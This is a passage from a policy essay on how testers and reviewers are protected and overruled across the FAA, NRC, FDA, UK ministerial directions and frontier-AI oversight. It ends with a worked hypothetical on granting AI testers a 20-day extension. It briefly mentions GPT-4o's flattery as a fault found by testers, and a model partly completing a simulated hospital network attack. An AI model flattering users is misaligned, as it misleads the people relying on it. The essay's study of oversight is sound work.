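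This case is partly encouraging because the FAA learned of the pressure and acted on it. But it happened three years after the law took effect, and the whole proposed fine is a small fraction of the price of one 737 MAX. The number of such cases is a poor guide to whether the law works, because more of them could mean that Boeing is applying more pressure or that delegates have become more willing to report it.

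### Dissent at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets any employee file a "differing professional opinion" against an agency position. A panel of colleagues who did not work on the decision reviews the objection, and the employee can suggest one panel member. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal. The process guarantees the employee a written answer, which the FDA's reviewers never got when Schultz cleared the Menaflex knee implant.

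Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed such an opinion in July 2013. He argued that newly studied earthquake faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that it should shut down until its owner showed it was safe. The NRC rejected his appeal in September 2014, and the plant kept running throughout. Peck got a hearing from people outside his own chain of command, but the process took 14 months, which is too slow for a dispute about a launch a week away.

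In 2016, seven of the NRC's electrical engineers bypassed its internal process and petitioned the agency as private citizens, using a procedure meant for the public. They wanted it to act on a flaw, discovered in 2012, in the power supplies of nearly every American reactor. If they thought a public petition was their best chance of a quick response, the internal channels were not working well for them.

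Individual cases like these are easier to find than a success rate, and even a success rate would be hard to interpret. If managers reject nine objections out of ten, the channel could be a sham, or employees could feel free to raise doubtful points. Comparing dissenters' careers over time with those of similar colleagues would be more informative.

The process also protects only the staff, not the commissioners above them. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one commissioner, Christopher Hanson, who said he was given no cause. A reviewer with a secure job can still write an honest objection, but the people who receive it may be more worried about their own jobs.

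### Boards, whistleblowers and auditors in AI

OpenAI's strongest protection on paper is its board's Safety and Security Committee. Altman sat on it from its formation in May 2024 until that September. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee.

The committee gained outside backing in October 2025, when OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its conversion into a more conventional company. Their conditions keep the committee under the nonprofit that controls the business. The committee can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk limits. Kolter may attend the business's board meetings but may not be a director. On safety questions, the directors must put OpenAI's mission ahead of shareholders' returns.

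The committee has more power than the Pentagon's test director because it can stop a model. But its members are part-time directors who depend on reports from staff who work for Altman. If a tester leaves a skipped test out of the report, the committee cannot object to it. It is also unknown whether the committee has ever stopped a model. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. It is also unclear what part the committee played when OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra the next year.

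California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents at companies developing the most advanced models. Since January 2026, the law has barred these companies from punishing such employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or their own superiors about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for reports and send their directors regular updates on those reports.

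Suppose an employee reports that a model got four days of testing when it needed ten. The law clearly protects her if losing those six days created a substantial danger of a catastrophe, but that is hard to establish because nobody knows what testers would have found in that time. The law also protects reports that a company has violated it, and it requires large companies to publish and follow a safety framework. Cutting the testing to four days is therefore a violation if the framework specifies ten, but her claim to protection is weaker if the framework requires only "appropriate" testing.

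So the value of the protection depends partly on how precisely companies write their own rules, and a company that fears complaints from its testers has a reason to keep its framework vague. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing such laws, says SB 53 generally trusts companies to design their safety practices while government bodies check their claims. It says California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be.

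SB 53 does not cover people who are not employees, such as outside testers. The attorney general must publish anonymous totals of employees' reports every year from 2027. Until then, no official count will exist of how often testers have used the law.

The newest arrangement has no track record yet. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had made a voluntary agreement with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to check against. A company that can choose, pay and dismiss its auditor has much the same power over it as Boeing has over its delegates, but no law forbids the company from interfering. Fixed terms for auditors would help, as would a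 rule that a company must explain to the government why it dropped an auditor.

### When protected testers are too cautious

Testers who are hard to fire and don't bear the consequences of delay may test for too long. The Pentagon's testing director does not lose money when a tank is late, and the commander who needs the tank has no vote on the test plan.

In the earlier made-up example, if releasing a flawed product causes a loss of 1,000, testers who feel only a fifth of the loss from delay choose 64 days instead of the best 32, which raises the expected loss from 52 to 68. An executive who feels only a fifth of the loss from a flaw skips testing, and the expected loss is 100. If the flaw causes a loss of only 300, the testers choose 40 days and the expected loss is 44, compared with 30 for no testing. Letting cautious testers set the date is therefore better than letting such an executive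 decide when the product is very dangerous, but it can be worse than no testing when the product is less dangerous.

However, most of these rules do not give testers control of the schedule. They protect what testers report and leave the decision to someone else, as happened at NASA under Griffin in 2006. An overcautious tester there can force an administrator to overrule him in front of colleagues, which is unpleasant but quick. The objection is stronger against the Pentagon's director, who can hold up a programme by refusing to approve its test plan, and against OpenAI's committee, which can stop a release indefinitely.

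A 2011 review by the Pentagon's test office and its weapons buyers examined 67 delayed weapons programmes. It found that difficulty in conducting tests had contributed to delays in only eight, while in 56 of the 67 the weapon had performed badly in testing. The test office had an interest in that finding, but the buyers did not. Starliner fits the same pattern. For 41 months of the five years before its crewed flight, a launch was planned within the next six months, and the date kept slipping because the work was not finished.

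Testers often get blamed for the time engineers spend fixing problems that the tests found. Testers do cause some delays themselves, however, and protecting their jobs doesn't discourage those.

### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who can remove the testers | Who pays | Who gets the report | Power to block | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon test office | President can dismiss the director; defence secretary cut the staff | Defence budget; programmes pay for tests | Defence secretary and Congress | Until the report arrives | Still reporting after losing most of its civilian posts |
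| NASA technical authorities | NASA's leaders | NASA, separately from projects | Senior managers, up to the administrator | No final veto | Overruled in 2006; agreed with the decision in 2024 |
| Boeing's delegates | Boeing | Boeing | FAA | Can refuse to sign | FAA alleged interference in 2025 |
| NRC dissent process | NRC managers | NRC | Senior managers | No | Diablo Canyon objection rejected after 14 months |
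| OpenAI's safety committee | OpenAI's nonprofit board | OpenAI | Committee receives staff reports | Yes | Chair would not say |
| SB 53 | Company, but not for a protected report | Company | State or federal officials, or superiors | No | First official totals due from 2027 |
| Auditors at six AI companies | Probably the company | Company | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | None yet |

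## Rules that make delay accountable

A protected tester can always ask for one more test, and the delay harms the people waiting for the product. In April 2016 Janet Woodcock, then head of the FDA's drug centre, told a public meeting that reviewers work hard to avoid approving a useless drug but often give little thought to "failing to approve a drug that actually works". She argued that most of the harm from that second mistake falls on patients, who traditionally have little say in the standard. The speech appears in Borio's *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (2016), an internal FDA memo.

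In the Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), President Trump made a similar complaint about nuclear power. He pointed out that the NRC charges applicants by the hour, so longer reviews bring in more fees, and that only two of the reactors it has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. That count is weak evidence against the regulator, because utilities also abandoned reactors when costs rose and electricity demand grew more slowly than expected. Trump's other point, that the alternatives to nuclear power carry risks too, is stronger, because if a safe reactor opens two years late and a coal plant runs in its place, the smoke will probably kill some people.

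Voters can punish a minister for a disaster or a shortage of medicine only if they know the minister made the decision, so any decision to overrule testers should be public. The case for letting company executives overrule testers is weaker, because the public did not choose the executives.

### A written order to proceed

British ministers have a formal way to overrule officials who object to spending. The most senior civil servant in a department is usually its "accounting officer", who answers to Parliament for the department's spending. According to the Institute for Government, a research group in London, this official can object on grounds of regularity, propriety, value for money or feasibility. The first two concern whether the spending stays within what Parliament has authorised. If the minister still wants to go ahead, the official must ask for a written order, called a ministerial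 direction. The official then carries out the decision, and the minister bears responsibility for it.

A direction usually follows a long argument. Peter Riddell, a former head of the institute, told Civil Service World that permanent secretaries want one as protection when a parliamentary committee questions them. For the same reason, the minister may prefer not to sign one.

According to *Ministerial Directions*, the government's official list, the government has been expected since 2011 to publish directions unless they must stay confidential. It published none between 2011 and 2014. Perhaps ministers gave way whenever officials objected, or perhaps officials avoided asking for directions. The Institute for Government found 19 in 2020, compared with an average of fewer than three a year over the previous decade. Many of the 19 approved emergency spending during the pandemic, when officials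 could not show in time that a loan scheme was good value. A high count can mean that ministers were taking risks openly in an emergency.

It can also mean that directions have become routine. agendaNi's *Ministerial directions* counts 36 in Northern Ireland before the pandemic and 56 in England, which has about 30 times the population. Some of Northern Ireland's later directions arose only because its politicians had not agreed a budget.

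Governments can also publish directions late. On 29 June 2015 ministers ordered officials to pay a £3 million grant to Kids Company, a children's charity, despite an objection about value for money. The government published the direction 17 days later, on 16 July, and the charity collapsed in early August. The direction did not save the money, but it made clear that the decision was the ministers'. The Institute for Government argued that prompt publication should be standard. A 17-day delay would be too long for a dispute about an AI model due for release the following week.

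The procedure should transfer fairly well to open decisions about risk. Most directions since 1990 have concerned value for money, which is largely a judgment ministers are entitled to make. Feasibility is closer to a test result. A minister can order officials to proceed with a project they think unworkable, but the officials don't have to declare that it will work, and testers need the same protection for their findings.

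However, an accounting officer has a personal duty to Parliament and is the most senior official in the department. A tester is usually several levels below the person who would have to sign, and has less to gain from demanding a signature. It is also easier to check afterwards whether the government wasted money than whether it took a foolish risk that happened to do no harm.

### Overruling the reviewers on eteplirsen

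Woodcock's 2016 speech was about eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The disease affects about one boy in 3,600. The muscles of boys who have it make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells from strain, so they lose the ability to walk and usually die in their teens, twenties or thirties. No approved drug treated the underlying disease. Eteplirsen, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, was meant to help the roughly 13% of patients with suitable mutations make a shortened form of dystrophin.

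Under a rule called accelerated approval, the FDA may approve a drug for a serious disease because it changes a substitute measure, if the change is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. For Sarepta's drug, the substitute measure was dystrophin, so the company did not have to prove before approval that the boys got better.

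The evidence for the drug was weak. The main trial began with 12 boys, and after 24 weeks those on the drug did no better on a walking test than those on a placebo. A 2013 article had reported large increases in dystrophin, which raised families' hopes. But when Sarepta used better methods on samples taken after 180 weeks, the boys' dystrophin averaged only 0.93% of the normal level.

The review team unanimously opposed approval, and in April 2016 the FDA's outside advisers voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval. On 4 May Woodcock told the team she had reached a different conclusion, although she had not yet seen drafts of its final reviews. Ellis Unger, who headed the office responsible, and other senior staff urged her to wait for more data. The FDA let its 26 May target date pass and asked Sarepta to measure dystrophin in muscle samples from another trial. In a letter, Woodcock promised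 approval within four working days of receiving the data if they showed a "meaningful increase".

The results arrived on 27 June. The boys' dystrophin had risen by an average of 0.2% or 0.3% of the normal level, and only one of the 12 boys with usable results had gained more than 1%. Everyone agreed that the drug had increased dystrophin, but they disagreed about whether so small an increase was likely to help, and the letter had not defined "meaningful".

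Woodcock explained her reasons for approval in a memo dated 14 July. She argued that nobody had established a minimum useful amount of dystrophin and that older studies had measured low levels badly. She also said that even an extra six months of walking would matter to a boy and his family. Unger replied that she had shown no link between such a tiny increase in dystrophin and any benefit. He wanted Sarepta to test higher doses, and he feared that approval would give families false hope and suggest that political pressure guided the agency. On 18 July he appealed to the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf.

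An internal board under Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist, examined how Woodcock had reached the decision. It found that Unger had a fair chance to make his case and that Woodcock had considered the relevant evidence. But the board was troubled that she had pushed for approval early and left little time for comments. By July most of the reviewers had stopped criticising her reasoning because they thought objecting was pointless. Borio considered the data inadequate, and the board urged Califf to review the science or convene experts to do so.

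Califf let the approval stand. He later said he "didn't think a political appointee should be delving into individual product decisions" (BioCentury, *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision*, 2016). His 13-page ruling also called for a correction or retraction of the 2013 article (BioSpace, *Saga Continues for Sarepta as FDA Head Calls for Retraction*). The FDA approved eteplirsen on 19 September and published the ruling the same day (Retraction Watch, *Amid controversial Sarepta approval decision, FDA head calls for key study retraction*).

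This override was much better documented than the Menaflex clearance. A reader can see what each side thought the data showed, who decided and why. The file even records that Woodcock told the board Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", meaning that without approval it would lack the money to keep studying eteplirsen and similar drugs. That money might have helped future patients, but keeping a company solvent is a separate question from whether its drug works.

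The appeal also delayed approval, which came 67 days after Woodcock's memo. If the drug works, some boys lost two months of treatment. Duchenne researchers complained to the FDA about the delay in a letter of 28 July, which UCLA (2016) posted. The delay could have been longer, but Woodcock and Unger agreed to skip a panel review that might have taken another 50 working days.

Ten years later, it is still unclear who was right. RAPS reported in 2016 that the FDA required Sarepta to run another trial. NeurologyLive expected that trial to finish towards the end of 2024, but the registry record on DataLookout, *A Study to Compare Safety and Efficacy of High Doses of Eteplirsen*, gives 7 September 2026 as the date of its main measurements. No results seem to be public yet.

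A nine-year trial of two similar Sarepta drugs found no statistically significant benefit over a placebo in how fast patients climbed stairs (Beaney, 2025, *Two of Sarepta’s DMD drugs fail to meet primary endpoint*). According to Fierce Biotech's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs*, Sarepta had changed the trial's main measure about a year before the results and still planned to seek full approval. The trial did not test eteplirsen, but it weakens the case that small increases in dystrophin help.

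### Clocks that stop

The FDA let its target date for eteplirsen pass because it lacked a piece of evidence. Rules can allow for missing evidence by pausing the review clock. When the FDA reviews a device by the quick route that ReGen used, it aims to decide within 90 days. If reviewers find on day 60 that the company left out a test, they can ask for it and stop the clock. The company has up to 180 days to answer. The clock then resumes at day 60, which leaves the reviewers 30 days to read the answer.

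Pausing the review clock removes one reason to approve a product with a question still open, but either side can abuse it. A company can send a weak application and finish its work while the clock is stopped, and a reviewer running late can ask an unnecessary question to stop it. During the 2000s the FDA met most of its device targets while companies waited longer for decisions, partly because reviewers stopped the clock more often. Since 2012 the agency and the industry have also tracked the total time, including pauses.

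When a company submits major new data during a drug review, the FDA usually extends the review by a fixed three months. *FDA Extends Deramiocel Review for Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy After HOPE-3 Amendment* (Pasculli, 2026) reports that the maker of deramiocel, another Duchenne treatment, submitted two-year results from patients who had continued taking it, and the agency moved its decision date to 22 November 2026. Both the reason for the extension and the new date were public.

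Trump's nuclear order of May 2025 leaves much less room for delay. It told the NRC to write rules requiring a final decision on any new reactor within 18 months, and on the continued operation of an existing one within a year. The NRC may pause these deadlines only for "applicant failure". If a company fails to supply a safety analysis, the NRC can presumably wait for it. But if the NRC's own staff discover an earthquake fault in month 16, the order gives them no extra time. The NRC would also lose money by running late, because the rules would cap the hourly fees it can collect.

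No reactor gets a licence automatically when the 18 months run out, so the NRC could still refuse. But the order requires that a "reasonably diligent applicant" be able to complete the process in time, which would make it awkward to refuse a company that had done everything the staff asked.

The order also called for staff cuts, though it allowed the licensing teams to grow. It reduced the NRC's outside committee of reactor safety experts to the legal minimum. GAO's *Nuclear Power* reports that the agency lost a net total of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. The order can't have caused all of those losses, since the count starts ten months before Trump signed it. Congress had given the NRC new powers to hire quickly and pay more, but by July 2026 the agency had used neither, though it had paid performance bonuses to 18 people.

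Some decisions have become faster. A year after the order, the NRC had renewed 18 operating licences and finished one review, for the Robinson plant, in under 12 months, a record for that type of review. POWER Magazine quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, calling the order "the catalyst". But *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) quotes an NRC official who credits AI tools with shortening reviews. Both may have helped. Renewing the licence of a plant with decades of operating records is also easier than judging a new design, so these results are weak evidence on whether 18 months is enough for a new reactor. Nobody seems to have traced an unsafe decision to the order, but a design flaw could take many years to appear.

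The NRC is also late with the new rules, which Trump told it to finish by November 2026. It proposed a 553-page licensing rule that summer (Patel 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). In September, Nieh said the work would continue "well into next year" (Murphy 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). The NRC evidently could not settle every open question about reactor rules in 18 months, and it may not be able to settle every question about some reactors in that time either.

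### Agreeing on the tests beforehand

Disputes about extra time would be rarer if both sides agreed at the start which tests to run and which results would stop a release. Since 1997, drug companies have been able to ask the FDA for such an agreement before a trial begins. The agency can withdraw only if it later discovers an important scientific problem.

That exception is necessary, but it can leave a company feeling cheated. Under an agreement with the FDA, Amarin ran a trial of Vascepa, a purified fish-oil drug, and showed that it lowered triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. In 2013 the FDA withdrew from the agreement because trials of other drugs had suggested that lowering triglycerides might not prevent heart attacks. Five years later a larger trial found that Vascepa cut heart attacks, strokes and related events by about a quarter, although some researchers think the placebo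 exaggerated the benefit. The FDA had a sound scientific reason to withdraw, but its decision may have kept a useful drug from some patients.

An agreed plan for an AI model would need a similar exception, since testers may notice a fault that nobody planned to look for, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery. To stop testers from using the exception whenever they want more time, a rule could require them to explain what they might find in each extension and how it would affect the decision. The FDA's letter to Sarepta came close, since it specified the test, the samples and the time needed to read the results, but it didn't give a number for "meaningful". If it had, Woodcock and Unger might still have disagreed about the right number, but they would have argued about it before either knew the result.

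A company also needs somewhere to complain if testers keep asking for more. American courts can order an agency to act after an unreasonable delay, but they are reluctant to. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), a federal appeals court agreed that the FDA was breaking the 180-day legal deadline for reviewing generic drugs. It still refused to order a faster review, because moving Barr to the front of the queue would only have pushed other companies back. A lawsuit is also too slow for a dispute about three weeks of testing. A reviewer outside the testing team who had to answer within days would be more useful.

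Limited release can reduce the harm from both releasing a product too late and releasing it too early. Some people get the product early while testers keep working, and a flaw harms fewer people before anyone finds it. The usual failure, as with the drug eteplirsen, is that a company already selling a product has less reason to hurry a trial that might take it off the market. In 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before the agency grants accelerated approval. Early access to an AI model could end on a fixed date unless the developer had finished the remaining tests.

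### A hypothetical request for 20 more days

In this hypothetical example, a law gives a government testing team 30 days with a new AI model, bars the model's release during that time, and lets a minister grant one extension. (The American order of June 2026 gives nobody this power.) The team asks for 20 more days.

The team should have to give a reason for an extension because, on the formula's earlier figures, more testing would probably find nothing. The chance of a serious flaw was 10% at the start and fell to 2.4% after 30 days without finding one. Another 20 days would find an existing flaw 63% of the time, so the chance that the extension finds one is only 1.5%. But suppose that on day 22 the model completed four of the five steps in a simulated attack on a hospital network, then stopped for no clear reason. The team now puts the chance of a serious flaw at 10% again. The table assumes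 that releasing a model with the flaw would do as much harm as 1,000 ordinary days of delay.

| Reason for the request | Chance that 20 days find a flaw | Expected harm avoided | Cost of 20 days to the public | Cost to a company in a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More time would be useful | 1.5% | 15 | 20 | 100 |
| The unexplained attack result | 6.3% | 63 | 20 | 100 |

The minister should refuse the first request and grant the second. If the harm from a flaw were 10,000, both would be worth granting.

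The team must file a one- or two-page request by day 25. The request describes the attack result, explains why 30 days were not enough, and gives the team's estimates of 10% and 63%. It also states what would change the team's advice. For example, if the model completes the attack in two attempts out of ten, the team will advise against release without stronger safeguards. Finally, the request gives the shortest extension that would still be useful. Testing for ten more days would find the flaw 39% of the time, so the minister could offer that as a compromise, although these estimates also justify the second ten days.

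The minister has three days to answer. To refuse, he must either give evidence that the team's estimates are wrong or accept them and explain why releasing now is worth the risk. For example, he might write that hospitals need the model to repair their own systems, and that he accepts a 6% chance of missing a flaw the team could have found. He must sign the refusal himself and may not edit the request.

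Both documents go to the company, the chairs of two legislative committees, and everyone who tested the model. The public gets them on the day of release, without details that would help an attacker.

If the minister doesn't answer by day 30, the team automatically gets its 20-day extension, and the published record shows that he did not reply. If the team files nothing, the window closes on day 30. The extension ends automatically on day 50, and a second one requires a new finding and the signature of the head of government. If the company cuts off the team's access for four days, the team gets those days back. If the team spends the extension on something else, the company can ask an independent reviewer to end it, and the reviewer must decide within five days.

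### Secrecy, quiet pressure and a rival's launch

A minister could weaken the procedure by classifying both documents. British practice partly addresses this. According to a Treasury reply on Parallel Parliament's *Question to the HM Treasury*, the accounting officer shares a confidential direction with the chairs of two parliamentary committees, explains why it must be secret and says when the secrecy should end. The same rule would suit the AI request, but the government should also publish immediately that the team asked for 20 days and that the minister refused. The arrangement still fails if both chairs are the minister's allies and choose not to ask questions.

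Quiet pressure is harder to deal with, because a manager can tell the team on day 24 that a request would be unwelcome. If the team then makes no request, nobody has to refuse one. One remedy is to require each tester to sign a statement at the end of every window that either lists important tests left undone or confirms that there were none. Frightened testers may sign false statements, but they would be responsible for them, and some will refuse. Testers also need the protection from retaliation that the better rules for testers provide. The minister should not reveal his preferred outcome before he reads the request. Woodcock's reviewers were free to object, but several gave up because they already knew what she would decide.

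Now suppose the company learns on day 27 that a rival will launch in a week. The table assumes that the company then loses five times as much as the public from each day of delay. The company would lose 100 by waiting and will press the minister to refuse, but the public would still lose only 20 and avoid an expected harm of 63. The minister may side with the company, but he has to write down whose loss he is counting. If he believes that a foreign rival's lead would hurt the whole country, he can say so and give his own figure for the public's loss. That figure would have to be more than about three times the ordinary rate to justify refusing.

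Holding this model back will also protect fewer hospitals if the rival's newly launched model can already carry out the same attack. But on day 27, perhaps nobody outside the rival company will know what its model can do. If the same law covers the rival, its model will also go through a 30-day window, and its testers can ask for more time. If the law doesn't cover the rival, the minister could let hospitals and other trusted users have the first model while the team finishes its 20 extra days of testing, and keep the wider release for day 50.
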